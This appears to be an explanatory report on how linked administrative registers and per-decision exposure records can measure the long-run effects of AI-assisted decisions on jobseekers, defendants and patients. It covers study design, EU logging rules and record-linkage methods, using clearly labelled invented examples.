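# Using administrative registries to measure the long-run effects of AI-assisted decisions

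## What administrative registers record, and why a model's test scores do not show its effects

Administrative registers, such as payrolls, hospital admissions, school marks and loan accounts, are the records that public bodies and firms keep on everyone they deal with in order to do their work. Few were created for research, but they run for decades and often cover whole populations. Researchers can join one person's records from several registers, which is called linkage, to find out what happened to that person long after an official, a doctor or a bank made a decision. Economists and epidemiologists have long used linked records to study schools, medicines and welfare programmes.

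Registers now also have a use in measuring the effects of AI-assisted decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which a predictive or generative model supplied a score, a recommendation or some text, regardless of who had the final say. Job centres, courts, hospitals, schools and lenders make many such decisions. Agencies usually judge the model by deployment metrics, the measures available when the tool is introduced, such as accuracy, detection rate or time saved. However, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in the working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that accurate tools sometimes fail to improve the health, schooling or employment of the people they score. Finding out whether those people were better off years later requires data on their later outcomes, and registers are often the only practical source.

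### The registers and the numbers that join them

The population register connects the other registers. In the Nordic countries, it covers every resident and allows almost complete follow-up, according to *Nordic Health Registry-Based Research* (Laugesen, Ludvigsson and colleagues, 2021). It records the dates of births, deaths and moves into or out of the country, so when someone disappears from the payroll, a researcher can tell whether that person died, emigrated or only stopped working.

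Tax and employment registers record who worked, for which employer and what they earned, and benefit registers record who received unemployment, sickness or parental payments. Statistics Sweden combines both kinds of data in its *Longitudinal integrated database for health insurance and labour market studies (LISA)*. LISA has covered everyone aged 16 or over on the population register since 1990, and 15-year-olds since 2010. Researchers can use it to follow one person between work, unemployment and illness. The data on individuals are ready about 16 months after the date they describe, so any evaluation has to plan for that delay.

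Hospital registers record diagnoses and treatments, and have included outpatient visits since 1995 in Denmark and 2001 in Sweden. Cancer registers, set up mainly for research, list new tumours but not recurrences. Death registers record the cause of death. Statistics Denmark's *Registers and reference types* lists a register of primary and lower secondary school marks. Lenders and private credit bureaus often hold the records of loans, repayments and defaults, which makes them harder to link to the other records.

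Nordic registers are easy to join because each resident has a personal identity number, assigned at birth or immigration and, with rare exceptions, kept for life. Sweden introduced its number in 1947, Iceland in 1954, and Norway, Finland and Denmark in the 1960s, originally to keep track of tax payments. Hospitals, schools, banks and employers all use it, so researchers can join two registers by matching the numbers. The Norwegian hospital register dates from 1997, but Laugesen and colleagues note that it did not include the number before 2008, so its earlier records cannot be matched this way. The number also lets researchers link records from distant parts of a person's life. *Cohort Profile* describes a research programme on childhood cancer that joins cancer diagnoses in Denmark, Finland and Sweden to the social and economic records of the same people as adults.

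The United States has no population register and no national identity number. Not everyone has a Social Security number, and the census has never asked for it, as Alexander and Genadek explain in *Using administrative records to support the linkage of census data*. The Census Bureau matches records on name, age, address and similar details, and gives each match an anonymous key. About 90 per cent of records in censuses and major surveys since 2000 have a key. The rest differ systematically from these, and *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that earnings estimates restricted to linkable people tend to be too high.

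Britain also has to build its linked files. The largest for education is a Department for Education database that joins school, college and university records in England to earnings, tax and benefits data. It holds about 38 million records, according to ADR UK's *Longitudinal Education Outcomes*. Lucas (2026), in *DfE to test integrating NHS numbers into school systems*, reported in November that ministers were preparing to test health service numbers in schools' record systems as part of a plan for a single identifier, and that privacy experts feared misuse.

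### From the score to the person's later life

Suppose a job centre uses a model to predict which newly unemployed people will still be out of work in a year. The model gives each person a score based on their file, and a caseworker looks at the score and decides whether to offer a training course. The person may or may not take the course. Years later, the tax register records what they earned. An accuracy test covers only the score. The developer runs the model on old files and counts how often its predictions matched what happened, so the result would be the same even if caseworkers ignored every score.

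A model's problems can start with the choice of what it predicts. Liu and colleagues discuss a widely used American tool that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Black patients faced barriers to care and so cost less than white patients with similar needs, a problem that better cost predictions would not have fixed. The tool looked fair when analysts checked it against costs, but much less fair when they checked it against health.

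Then somebody has to act on the score. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it. Alerts can also wear people out. One hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised alerts on 18 per cent of all inpatients in an outside test and still missed 67 per cent of the patients who had it.

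Acting on a prediction also requires staff and places, and ranking the people in a queue more accurately does not shorten the queue. A digital health programme that did well in a pilot failed in a larger trial because the organisation had too few workers, and each additional patient delayed help for the others.

Even if the model predicts the right outcome, the caseworker acts on the prediction and the course has room, the course may do little for the people the model selects. Y(0) is a person's outcome without the course, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. A risk model estimates Y(0), but the benefit of the course is Y(1) − Y(0), and people at high risk don't necessarily benefit more. Some have problems that a course can't solve, while some people at moderate risk need only a little help. An American programme gave unemployment claimants a score from 1 to 20 and required those with high scores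 to attend employment services. Its model predicted better than those of other states, yet the study that Liu and colleagues describe found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency may still decide to serve the worst-off first, and there are decent moral reasons to, but that is a judgement about who deserves help, which can't be settled by how accurate the model is.

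Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a good forecast, because umbrellas work for everybody and carrying one does not change the weather. A doctor choosing a drug needs more than a forecast, because the drug is supposed to change the outcome, as are most public services.

### What would have happened otherwise

For a jobseeker who took the course, Y(0) is the outcome they would have had without it. Even a complete register cannot record this counterfactual, so researchers compare groups, ideally formed by random assignment.

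In a hypothetical trial with invented numbers, the job centre shows caseworkers the score for 1,000 randomly chosen jobseekers and hides it for another 1,000. Three years later, the researchers look up who has a job. The table sorts the jobseekers in each group by how showing the score would affect their enrolment. Nobody could sort real jobseekers this way, but doing so here makes the arithmetic easier to see.

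| Jobseekers, by how the score affects enrolment | Number in each group | In work after three years, score shown | In work after three years, score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the course either way | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Take the course only if the caseworker sees the score | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Do not take the course either way | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 510 |

A real study would have the bottom row and the enrolment figures, 500 people on the course in one group and 300 in the other. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not caseworkers used the tool or followed it. It measures the effect of showing caseworkers the score, which here is 55 per cent minus 51 per cent, or 4 percentage points.

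The complier effect, also known as the local average treatment effect, is the effect on the people whose treatment the assignment changed, here the 200 in the second row. The researchers cannot identify these people, but they know that showing the score raised enrolment by 20 percentage points. If the whole 4-point gain in employment came from these people, the gain among them was 4 divided by 0.20, or 20 points. This matches the second row, where 60 per cent are in work with the course and 40 per cent without it.

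That division requires two assumptions in addition to the lottery. The score must affect people's working lives only through the course, and it must not lead caseworkers to withhold the course from anyone who would otherwise have had it. If caseworkers also call in high-scoring people more often, or cut their benefits sooner, the 20-point figure combines the effects of those actions with the effect of the course. The 4-point figure doesn't depend on either assumption, which is a good reason to report it first.

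Within the group whose scores were visible, comparing people who took the course with people who did not understates what the course did for the 200. Of the 500 who took it, 300 were in work, against 250 of the 500 who did not. That gap of 10 percentage points is half the course's effect on the 200, because the jobseekers who did not take the course had better prospects to begin with than the 200 would have had without help.

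### A better decision and a helpful service

Whether such a tool improved decisions is a separate question from whether the service or refusal that followed helped the person, though people often confuse the two. In the invented example, the course clearly helped the 200, but that doesn't show that using the score was a good way to choose them. The centre filled 200 more places when caseworkers saw the score, and filling 200 more places at random might have done as much good. To test whether the score improved selection, researchers would have to hold the number of places fixed and compare filling them with and without the score.

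If the course wasted people's time, though, a tool that got more of them onto it would leave them worse off. An accurate tool that caseworkers trusted could then do more harm than an inaccurate one they ignored.

Measuring the effect of a risk score may reveal little about the effect of the decisions it informs. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score when setting conditions for release before trial, and they followed the defendants for two years. Liu and colleagues report that the score made a negligible difference to judges' decisions overall, and that there were few notable differences in what defendants went on to do. This is useful to know about the score, but it provides almost no evidence on whether detention harms people, because so few detentions changed that the divisor in the table is close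 to zero.

### Outcomes that only some people can have

Bail is also the standard example of selective labels, the problem that some outcomes can be observed only for people who received a particular decision. A court wants a model to predict which defendants will miss their hearings, but a defendant in jail can't miss one. So the court can check the predictions only for defendants whom judges released.

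*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the recorded outcome as Y = Z × Y\*, where Y\* is what the person would do if released and Z is 1 for release and 0 for detention. Y is therefore zero for everyone in jail, whatever the value of Y\*, and a careless analyst will count detained defendants as having appeared in court.

Dropping the detained people from the data does not solve the problem, because judges see things that never reach the file. Suppose a young man has a bad record, but his sister is in the courtroom and promises to drive him to the hearing. The judge releases him and he turns up. Another man with the same record and no sister stays in jail. The model is trained only on the first man, so it predicts that people with such records are fairly low risk. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective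 labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard statistical corrections often fail even when the file holds everything the judge saw. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, for example, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from.

Linked registers solve part of this problem. Only released defendants can miss a hearing, but registers record earnings, hospital stays and deaths for both released and detained defendants. The tax office, for example, continues to record a detained man's wages after he leaves jail. Researchers still can't observe what he would have earned had the judge released him, so they need a research design to estimate it.

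### What leaves no record

Registers hold what an agency needed to write down. Hospital registers are nearly complete for heart attacks and hip fractures, which put people in hospital, but poor for high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and asthma, which family doctors often treat. Laugesen and colleagues add that these registers do not record how severe a disease is, and lack most of the important information about smoking, drinking and weight. If a tool helped family doctors catch diabetes early, the effect might not appear in a hospital register for years. Employers in Sweden pay for the first two weeks of sick leave, so short absences do not appear in the LISA database.

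Unregistered work is a particular problem in employment studies. A man who lays bricks for cash appears in the tax data to have no job. If a programme moves him onto a payroll at the same wage, the register shows a large gain in employment and earnings, though his life has hardly changed. Some records also reflect the agency's behaviour as much as the person's. A re-arrest depends partly on where the police patrol, so it is a doubtful measure of whether someone committed another crime.

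Registers mostly don't record wellbeing or dignity. If a caseworker pushes a jobseeker into a job he hates, he still counts as a success in the payroll data. Liu and colleagues warn that evaluators tend to undervalue dignity and autonomy because they are hard to count. Researchers can ask people directly, and Statistics Sweden allows them to combine questionnaire answers with the register data in LISA. But answering long questionnaires every year is a burden, and people drop out. The *International Journal of Population Data Science* summarises a review of 32 British evaluations of early childhood programmes in *Could routine data shape the future of early years support for UK families?* The review found that routine records could spare families much of that effort, but that gaps in the records currently limit what researchers can learn from them.

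## Choosing the comparison, the outcome and the number of years

Before researchers request records, they need to define the estimand, the exact effect they want to measure. This means specifying whom the effect is on, what the comparison is, which outcome to measure and after how long. Instead of asking "Did the risk score help?", which is too vague to answer, they could ask, "Among people who lost their jobs in 2026, how much did showing caseworkers the score change the share in work three years later, compared with using the office's old rules?"

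### What to compare the tool with

Studies usually compare officials who have access to the tool with officials who do not. This comparison gives the intention-to-treat effect, which an agency needs to know when deciding whether to buy or keep a tool. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

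The result also depends on what officials do without the tool, which Liu and colleagues call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". Officials often use a list of priority categories. Lists for housing vouchers, for example, combine local ties and health needs with ideas about who deserves help. A tool that beats a muddled list might not beat a tidier one, which would cost much less than the tool.

An agency that already has a tool may only want to compare two versions of the model. If both versions give the same advice about 90 per cent of people, any difference in outcomes must come from the other 10 per cent, and a 5-point gain among them is only half a point overall. It is therefore better to run both versions on everyone, show officials the advice from only one, and compare outcomes among the people for whom the advice differs.

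Comparing cases in which officials followed the tool with cases in which they overrode it won't show whether they should follow it more closely, because officials tend to override in unusual cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed methods to address this problem in bail decisions. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. In the working-paper version, they add that the other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so a ban on overriding would also prevent these judges' better decisions. In college advising, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive evidence that students did better because of their advisers' own judgement.

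The law often rules out a trial in which the tool decides alone, but researchers can still learn something about how it would do. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, returned to the Dane County bail trial, in which a lottery decided whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Let D be 1 if the judge demands cash bail and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be 1 if the defendant would miss a hearing or offend when released without bail. The judge can err by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved, or by releasing someone who does not. Nobody can count errors of the first kind, but they equal everyone who would have behaved minus those whom the judge released:

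P(error) = P(Y(0) = 0) − P(D = 0, Y(0) = 0) + P(D = 0, Y(0) = 1)

The first term is unknown, but the lottery makes it the same, on average, with and without the assessment, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. The other two terms concern released defendants, whose behaviour is on record. For the tool alone, researchers can calculate only a range, because they have no outcome for defendants whom the tool would have released but the judge detained.

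Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not reduce errors. Always following the recommendation would have produced more errors on missed hearings and violent crime, mainly by requiring bail from people who would not have missed a hearing or committed a violent crime. A large language model tested in place of the judge also did worse, though the model dated from 2024 or earlier. These are all errors in predicting what defendants would do, and they don't measure whether bail helped or harmed the defendant.

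Grimon and Mills (2025) similarly estimated in *Better Together?* that child protection workers in Colorado who had a tool did better than the tool would have done alone. One likely reason is that the tool's inputs left out the current allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud.

### How officials change with use

An official may use a tool differently after six months. At first, a caseworker might read the whole file and form a view before checking the score, which helps her find a few people she would have missed. Six months later, she has stopped opening low-scoring files, so she overlooks a man whose wife has just fallen ill. If the system then goes down for a week, she may be out of practice at judging files herself.

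*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these changes. The invented figures below are for clients whom caseworkers saw in month six.

| Caseworkers' history with the tool | Clients in work three years later |
|---|---|
| Never had it (N) | 50% |
| Got it for the first time in month six (F) | 54% |
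| Had it from the start and still have it (A) | 52% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it (R) | 48% |

The immediate effect is F − N, or 4 points. The habituation effect, the change from getting used to the tool, is A − F, or −2 points. Their sum is the global effect, A − N, or 2 points, which is what an agency gets from using the tool all the time. The skilling effect, R − N, is the effect of past use on decisions that officials now make unaided, and it is −2 points.

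Reporting only a trial's global effect would hide that the tool used to do twice as much good. If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, officials may have come to trust the tool too much or begun to ignore it. The figures can't distinguish these explanations, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, officials need practice before they use the tool on real cases.

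There is little evidence on lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it directly. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI in the three months after. Changes in season or the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment, which avoids this problem, but its 168 participants were solving reading problems, and those given AI used it only briefly. After the AI was taken away, they solved 76 per cent of the problems, against 89 per cent for people who never had it.

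To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning officials to four groups, which have the tool always, never, from staggered start dates or until staggered stop dates. Using four groups leaves fewer officials for measuring the global effect, so a small agency may do better with only the "always" and "never" groups. Many trials, including the Dane County trial, instead randomise each case, so the same official has the tool for some cases and not for others. The official gets only part of the normal exposure to the tool and carries habits from the assisted cases into the unassisted ones, which generally biases the estimate of the global effect. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changing behaviour at all.

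### Highest risk or greatest benefit

Suppose 3,000 unemployed people want 1,000 places on a course, and a model correctly sorts them into three equal groups by their risk of still being out of work in three years. Suppose also that the course multiplies everyone's odds of having a job by 1.65.

| Group of 1,000 | Out of work without the course | Out of work with the course | Extra people in work if this group gets all the places |
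|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 95% | 92% | 30 |
| Middle | 50% | 38% | 120 |
| Low risk | 5% | 3% | 20 |

Without the course, 1,500 of the 3,000 people are out of work three years later. Giving the places to the high-risk group reduces that to 1,470, and giving them to the middle group reduces it to 1,380. A lottery would reduce it to about 1,443. Serving the highest-risk people first, using an accurate score, therefore puts roughly half as many extra people in work as a lottery would. A worse model that mistakenly gave half the places to the middle group would put 75 extra people in work, and correcting its mistakes would lower that to 30.

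The course gives everyone the same amount of help, but it changes the outcome only for people close to the threshold for success. In *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2022) compare this to pushing people into a swimming pool, where a light tap is enough for someone at the edge but someone several feet away needs a shove. In their model, a modest amount of help has the largest effect on people whose chance of success is a little under 50 per cent.

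In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) report that text and email reminders raised the share of community college students in New York who renewed their financial aid applications on time from 37 to 43 per cent. They estimate that reminding only the half least likely to apply would have raised the share from 36.5 to about 38.5 per cent, less than a third of the full gain. Reminding a random half would have achieved about half of the full gain, and the best rule, which favoured students with middling chances of applying, would have achieved about three quarters.

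The middle group may not always gain most. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials, on subjects from job training to class sizes. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more, though the estimates were very uncertain. The class-size trial was the only one in which choosing people by their predicted benefit clearly beat choosing them by risk. The other trials had too little data to predict who would benefit.

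The Austrian employment service proposed, for cost reasons, to concentrate its help on people with middling job prospects. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, simulated such a policy on Swiss unemployment records and found it no more efficient than helping the people at highest risk first.

An agency therefore has to test at which level of risk people benefit most. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that a fairly small trial can show this, whereas learning how the benefit varies among people at the same risk can take far more data. In the table, serving high-risk people first would make sense to someone who values a job for one of them more than four times as much as a job for someone in the middle group.

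### Outcomes, years and groups

An agency's own records are easy to get, but its decisions can affect what they show. The Colorado tool predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. If high scores made workers quicker to remove children, removals would rise and the predictions would look accurate, whether or not any child was safer. Grimon and Mills instead used hospital records from the whole state, so that they could still see an injury if a child moved to another county. The agency can affect hospital records too, since an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old, untreated problem. The researchers therefore started counting 30 days after the random assignment. A study of a job centre could similarly use payroll data instead of the centre's own count of closed cases.

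A single outcome, such as having a job, is easy to understand. But when harm takes many forms and each is rare, an index that combines several outcomes can detect a change that no single outcome would reveal. Researchers usually divide each outcome by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between people, and average the results. This gives rare events more weight. A fall of one percentage point in an outcome that 2 per cent of people experience counts about three and a half times as much as the same fall in one that 40 per cent experience. Gains on one outcome can also offset harm on another, so researchers should report the components alongside the index.

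The number of years should depend on how the outcome develops. In the trials that Sharma and Wilder used, researchers measured sore throats four hours after surgery, headaches a year after acupuncture began, and the spending of very poor Indian families over seven years after a grant. People on a long training course have less time to look for work, so measuring their employment after six months could make a good course look harmful.

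Once the comparison group gets the tool, later decisions about its members no longer show what happens without it. With Sweden's 16-month delay, researchers studying decisions made in December 2026 would get three-year outcomes in about April 2031, which is why many look for earlier measures to use as substitutes.

Researchers also need to name in advance the groups they will compare. In the Swiss records, 43.6 per cent of women and 39.7 per cent of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points, while the gap between non-citizens and citizens was 15.8 points. Zezulka and Genin argue that a tool should be judged by its effect on gaps like these. In their simulation, forcing the predictions to satisfy two common fairness rules made it harder to close the gap between women and men. The level in each group matters too, because a gap can narrow just because the better-off group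 does worse. Estimates for small groups, such as the Black children who made up under 4 per cent of the Colorado sample, are very uncertain.

### Writing the plan before seeing the outcomes

Linked registers contain hundreds of possible outcomes. If a tool has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one statistically significant result. Researchers can guard against this by publishing a dated pre-analysis plan, which fixes their choices before anyone can see which ones make the tool look good.

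The plan should state the comparison and who is in the study, then name one main outcome, with the register and the exact codes that define it. It should set the dates when counting starts and stops, the weights in any index, the groups, the statistical model and the treatment of people who emigrate or whose records can't be linked. It should also say what the researchers will do if they are refused access to a register. When the outcomes are already in a register, the researchers have to write the plan before they get access to them, and should disclose anything they have already seen.

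It also needs a sample size. In the job-centre trial described earlier, chance alone could fairly easily produce the 4-point difference between the two groups of 1,000. The centre would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of that size, and more if it randomised caseworkers.

Researchers can still run analyses they think of later, provided they label them as unplanned. Grimon and Mills specified their hospital outcomes and the 30-day delay in advance, but not how to combine the outcomes into a harm index. They disclosed this and reported several alternatives.

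## Recording the AI's part in each decision and linking it to later records

A tax register can show that a woman who lost her job in 2026 was earning a salary in 2029, but not whether a model scored her in the meantime or whether her caseworker looked at the score. Tax offices have no reason to collect that information, and the job centre's file often holds only the decision. Unless the centre records the AI's part when the decision is made, researchers usually can't reconstruct it years later.

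Linking more registers can't supply a fact that no agency wrote down. Foust, Hoonhout and colleagues explain in *The Children's Data Network* that Californian children's programmes hold data on the children they serve, but not on what happened to those children before and afterwards, or on similar children they did not serve. Their research group fills in the other years by joining the records that agencies already hold on each child.

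Without a record of the AI's part in each decision, researchers may have to compare people from before the tool's launch with people from after it. If employment barely changed, they couldn't tell whether the tool was weak or caseworkers were ignoring it.

### What to store about each decision

The remedy is an exposure record, which stores what the AI showed, to whom and when, and what the official then decided. The table shows an invented example from a job centre.

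| Field | Invented entry | Use years later |
|---|---|---|
| Person key | Client 48213, tied to an identity number | Connects the decision to payroll, hospital and other records |
| Time | Score shown 9 March 2026, 10:42; decision 11:05 | Starts the clock for follow-up, and shows that the score came before the decision |
| Model version | 3.2, with a cutoff of 70 | The same score may mean something else after an update |
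| Score | 74 out of 100 | Allows comparisons between people at the same predicted risk |
| Whether the caseworker saw it | Yes | Separates a tool that nobody used from one that did not help |
| Recommendation | Offer the training course | The advice attached to a score can change |
| Final decision | Job-search help only | Shows what the client was actually offered |
| Override and reason | Yes, client starts college in April | May reveal facts that the model lacked |
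| Assignment group | Score shown | Preserves the comparison that the lottery created |

The assignment group is the most valuable field in a trial, and it is easy to lose if the only copy is in a project manager's spreadsheet. Researchers who have the person key, the date and the group can estimate the intention-to-treat effect even if every other field is missing.

The centre should also run the model for clients whose caseworkers don't see the score, and store the result. Researchers can then compare high-risk clients whose caseworkers saw the score with high-risk clients whose caseworkers didn't. For the same reason, the record has to cover everyone the model scored, including those who got no help.

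It is worth keeping a copy of the screen as well as the model's version number, because a change in the display could alter how people react even if the model stays the same. Liu and colleagues describe a chart for bail decisions that used to mark the higher-risk categories in red, although even those defendants posed a low risk overall. Its designers later switched to shades of green. Scores are also used at different times. Judges see a bail score before they decide on release, whereas hospitals may use a readmission score after discharge, to decide what further help a patient gets. Many agencies also use several models at different stages of a case, so researchers studying one model need to know what the others showed.

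Ordinary case software can destroy this history by storing only the current score. June's 58 then replaces March's 74, and a researcher will think that the caseworker offered help to a low-risk client. The software should instead add a row for each new score or decision and leave the old rows unchanged. Caseworkers should record their reasons when they override the AI, because they may remember them differently once they know how the client got on.

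### When the official uses a chat assistant

When a caseworker pastes a client's file into a general chat assistant and asks what to do, there is much less evidence of the AI's part in the decision. The assistant gives no score and often no clear recommendation. The supplier may change the model without telling the agency. If the caseworker uses her own account, the agency has no copy of the conversation, and even a saved conversation may contain nothing that identifies the client. She may also read the answer and then write the decision in her own words.

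An agency can make recording and linking easier by putting the assistant inside its case system, so that each conversation starts from a client's file and carries the person key. The system can then save the time, the model version, the question, the answer and the final decision letter. Somebody still has to turn the text into fields. Two people who don't know what later happened to the client could read each conversation separately and note whether the assistant suggested a decision, and which one.

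Random assignment makes the missing trace less of a problem. If the agency gives the assistant to randomly chosen caseworkers, researchers can compare the two groups' clients without reading any conversations. But caseworkers in the other group may use an assistant on their phones. Suppose that caseworkers with official access use one in 80 per cent of cases and the others in 30 per cent, and that each use raises the client's chance of work by 4 percentage points. The groups differ in use by only 50 points, so the trial would show a gain of 2 points. An anonymous survey of both groups would give the agency a rough idea of how often each uses an assistant.

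### European rules on keeping logs

The EU's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk systems, which include many of those used to decide on public benefits, credit and school places. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, these systems must be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a tool that scores jobseekers, the article doesn't specifically require the log to include a person key, an override or an assignment group.

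The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep its logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 19* sets the same minimum for providers, the firms that develop the systems or sell them under their own name. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so an agency whose logs sit on a supplier's server should make sure its contract entitles it to a copy. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Deployers must also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but this notice does not replace a record of what the official saw.

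These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July without changing the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

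Even then, the six-month minimum is short for a study of outcomes that take three to ten years. An agency that keeps logs only that long could delete the log of a January 2028 decision in July 2028. With a delay like Sweden's, researchers would receive the client's three-year outcome in about May 2032 and the ten-year outcome in 2039. An agency could argue that it should keep logs for years because the tool is meant to get people into lasting work, but the Act does not settle whether it can, and data protection law may require earlier deletion. A practical solution is to copy the few fields in the exposure record to a protected archive, if the agency has legal grounds to keep them, and let the bulky technical logs expire.

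Agencies also need to be able to find the records they keep. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that medium-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Public lists of algorithms

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, but these contain nothing about individual people, so they can't replace exposure records. The Dutch Algorithm Register, among the largest, held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, and 513 organisations had joined, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate prioritise new care providers. The entry shows that the tool is in use, but not how it ranked a particular provider or whether an inspector followed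 the ranking.

The Dutch interior ministry's guide to entries in the national algorithm register, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (MinBZK, 2024), includes fields for a system's purpose, data, supplier and risks, how staff use and check its results, and the months in which the organisation started and stopped using it. Each organisation needs its own entry, even for a shared tool, so researchers could use the start months to find towns that adopted the same tool at different times and compare their residents. However, a month is too coarse to show which clients a tool affected in its first weeks. The ministry also noted that the law did not yet make any field compulsory.

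A town's absence from the list is weak evidence that it had no tool. The Dutch government has said in its official publications, Officiële Bekendmakingen, that agencies need not register every AI system, for example if its effects are mainly indirect. In October, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported on two studies by the government's auditors. The auditors checked 37 entries from ten national bodies and found the administrative fields almost always in order, but the impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of cases. Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought. In a separate check of eight bodies, the auditors found measurable indicators that matched the algorithm's purpose in only two cases. Without such indicators, an agency will struggle to judge even the short-run results.

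### Matching the records

Once an agency has an exposure record, somebody has to match the people in it to the outcome registers. In the Colorado child protection study, for example, this meant linking child protection files to hospital records. Usually a separate team does the matching and gives researchers a file without names. If the law or the agencies don't let that team see names either, it can sometimes match encrypted versions of them.

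Exact linkage joins two records if they match on a chosen identifier. The team first puts the identity numbers in the same format and looks for invalid ones, which it can detect in many countries by using the number's check digit. It then joins records with the same number and investigates any client with several matches or none. Without a common number, the team can require a match on a combination such as full name, date of birth and postcode. This rule rarely joins records of different people, but it misses people who have moved, changed their name when they married or had their name misspelt.

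Probabilistic linkage allows for differences between records of the same person by giving each field a weight. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised the method in 1969. Let m be the probability that a field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. The weight is log₂(m/u) if the field agrees and log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if it differs. Each extra point of weight doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

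| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 95% | 1% | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Surname | 95% | 0.1% | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Date of birth | 98% | 0.005% | +14.3 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 80% | 0.1% | +9.6 | −2.3 |

Agreement on date of birth is strong evidence that two records belong to the same person, because strangers rarely share one. A different postcode is only weak evidence against a match, since people often move.

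Suppose the job centre has 10,000 clients and the tax register covers 5 million people. Comparing every client with everyone in the register would mean 50 billion pairs, so the team starts with pairs that share a date of birth. It then adds pairs that share a full name, in case somebody mistyped the date. It estimates u from how often fields agree by chance, and m either from pairs it already knows are correct or with a statistical procedure that doesn't need such pairs. It then adds up the weights for each selected pair. It might accept totals above 30, reject those below 20 and send the rest to clerical review, in which trained staff compare the two records by eye.

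A client whose details all agree with a tax record scores 40.4, and the team accepts the match. A client who has moved scores 28.5. Before any comparison, the odds that a given tax record is hers are about 1 to 5 million, or −22.3 on the same scale. Adding this to her score gives 6.2, or odds of roughly 70 to 1 that the record is hers, and a reviewer would probably accept it. If she has also married and changed her surname, her score falls from 28.5 to 14.3. The odds are then more than 250 to 1 against a match, so the team rejects the record even though it is hers.

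The method can mistake a client's twin for the client. A twin with a different first name but the same surname, birthday and postcode scores 29.5, more than the client who moved. Adding the weights assumes that fields agree or differ independently, but twins share most of these details for the same reason. A reviewer who notices the different first names can easily avoid the mistake.

### When linkage fails more often in one group

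In a hospital register, a person whose records fail to link looks the same as a person who stayed healthy. Suppose a tool has no effect, and 1,000 of the 10,000 people in each group later go to hospital. If the linkage finds 92 per cent of these patients in one group and 88 per cent in the other, researchers will count 920 and 880. The rates will appear to be 9.2 and 8.8 per cent, a false difference of 0.4 percentage points. A larger study won't remove this error, and with about 40,000 people in each group the false difference would be statistically significant.

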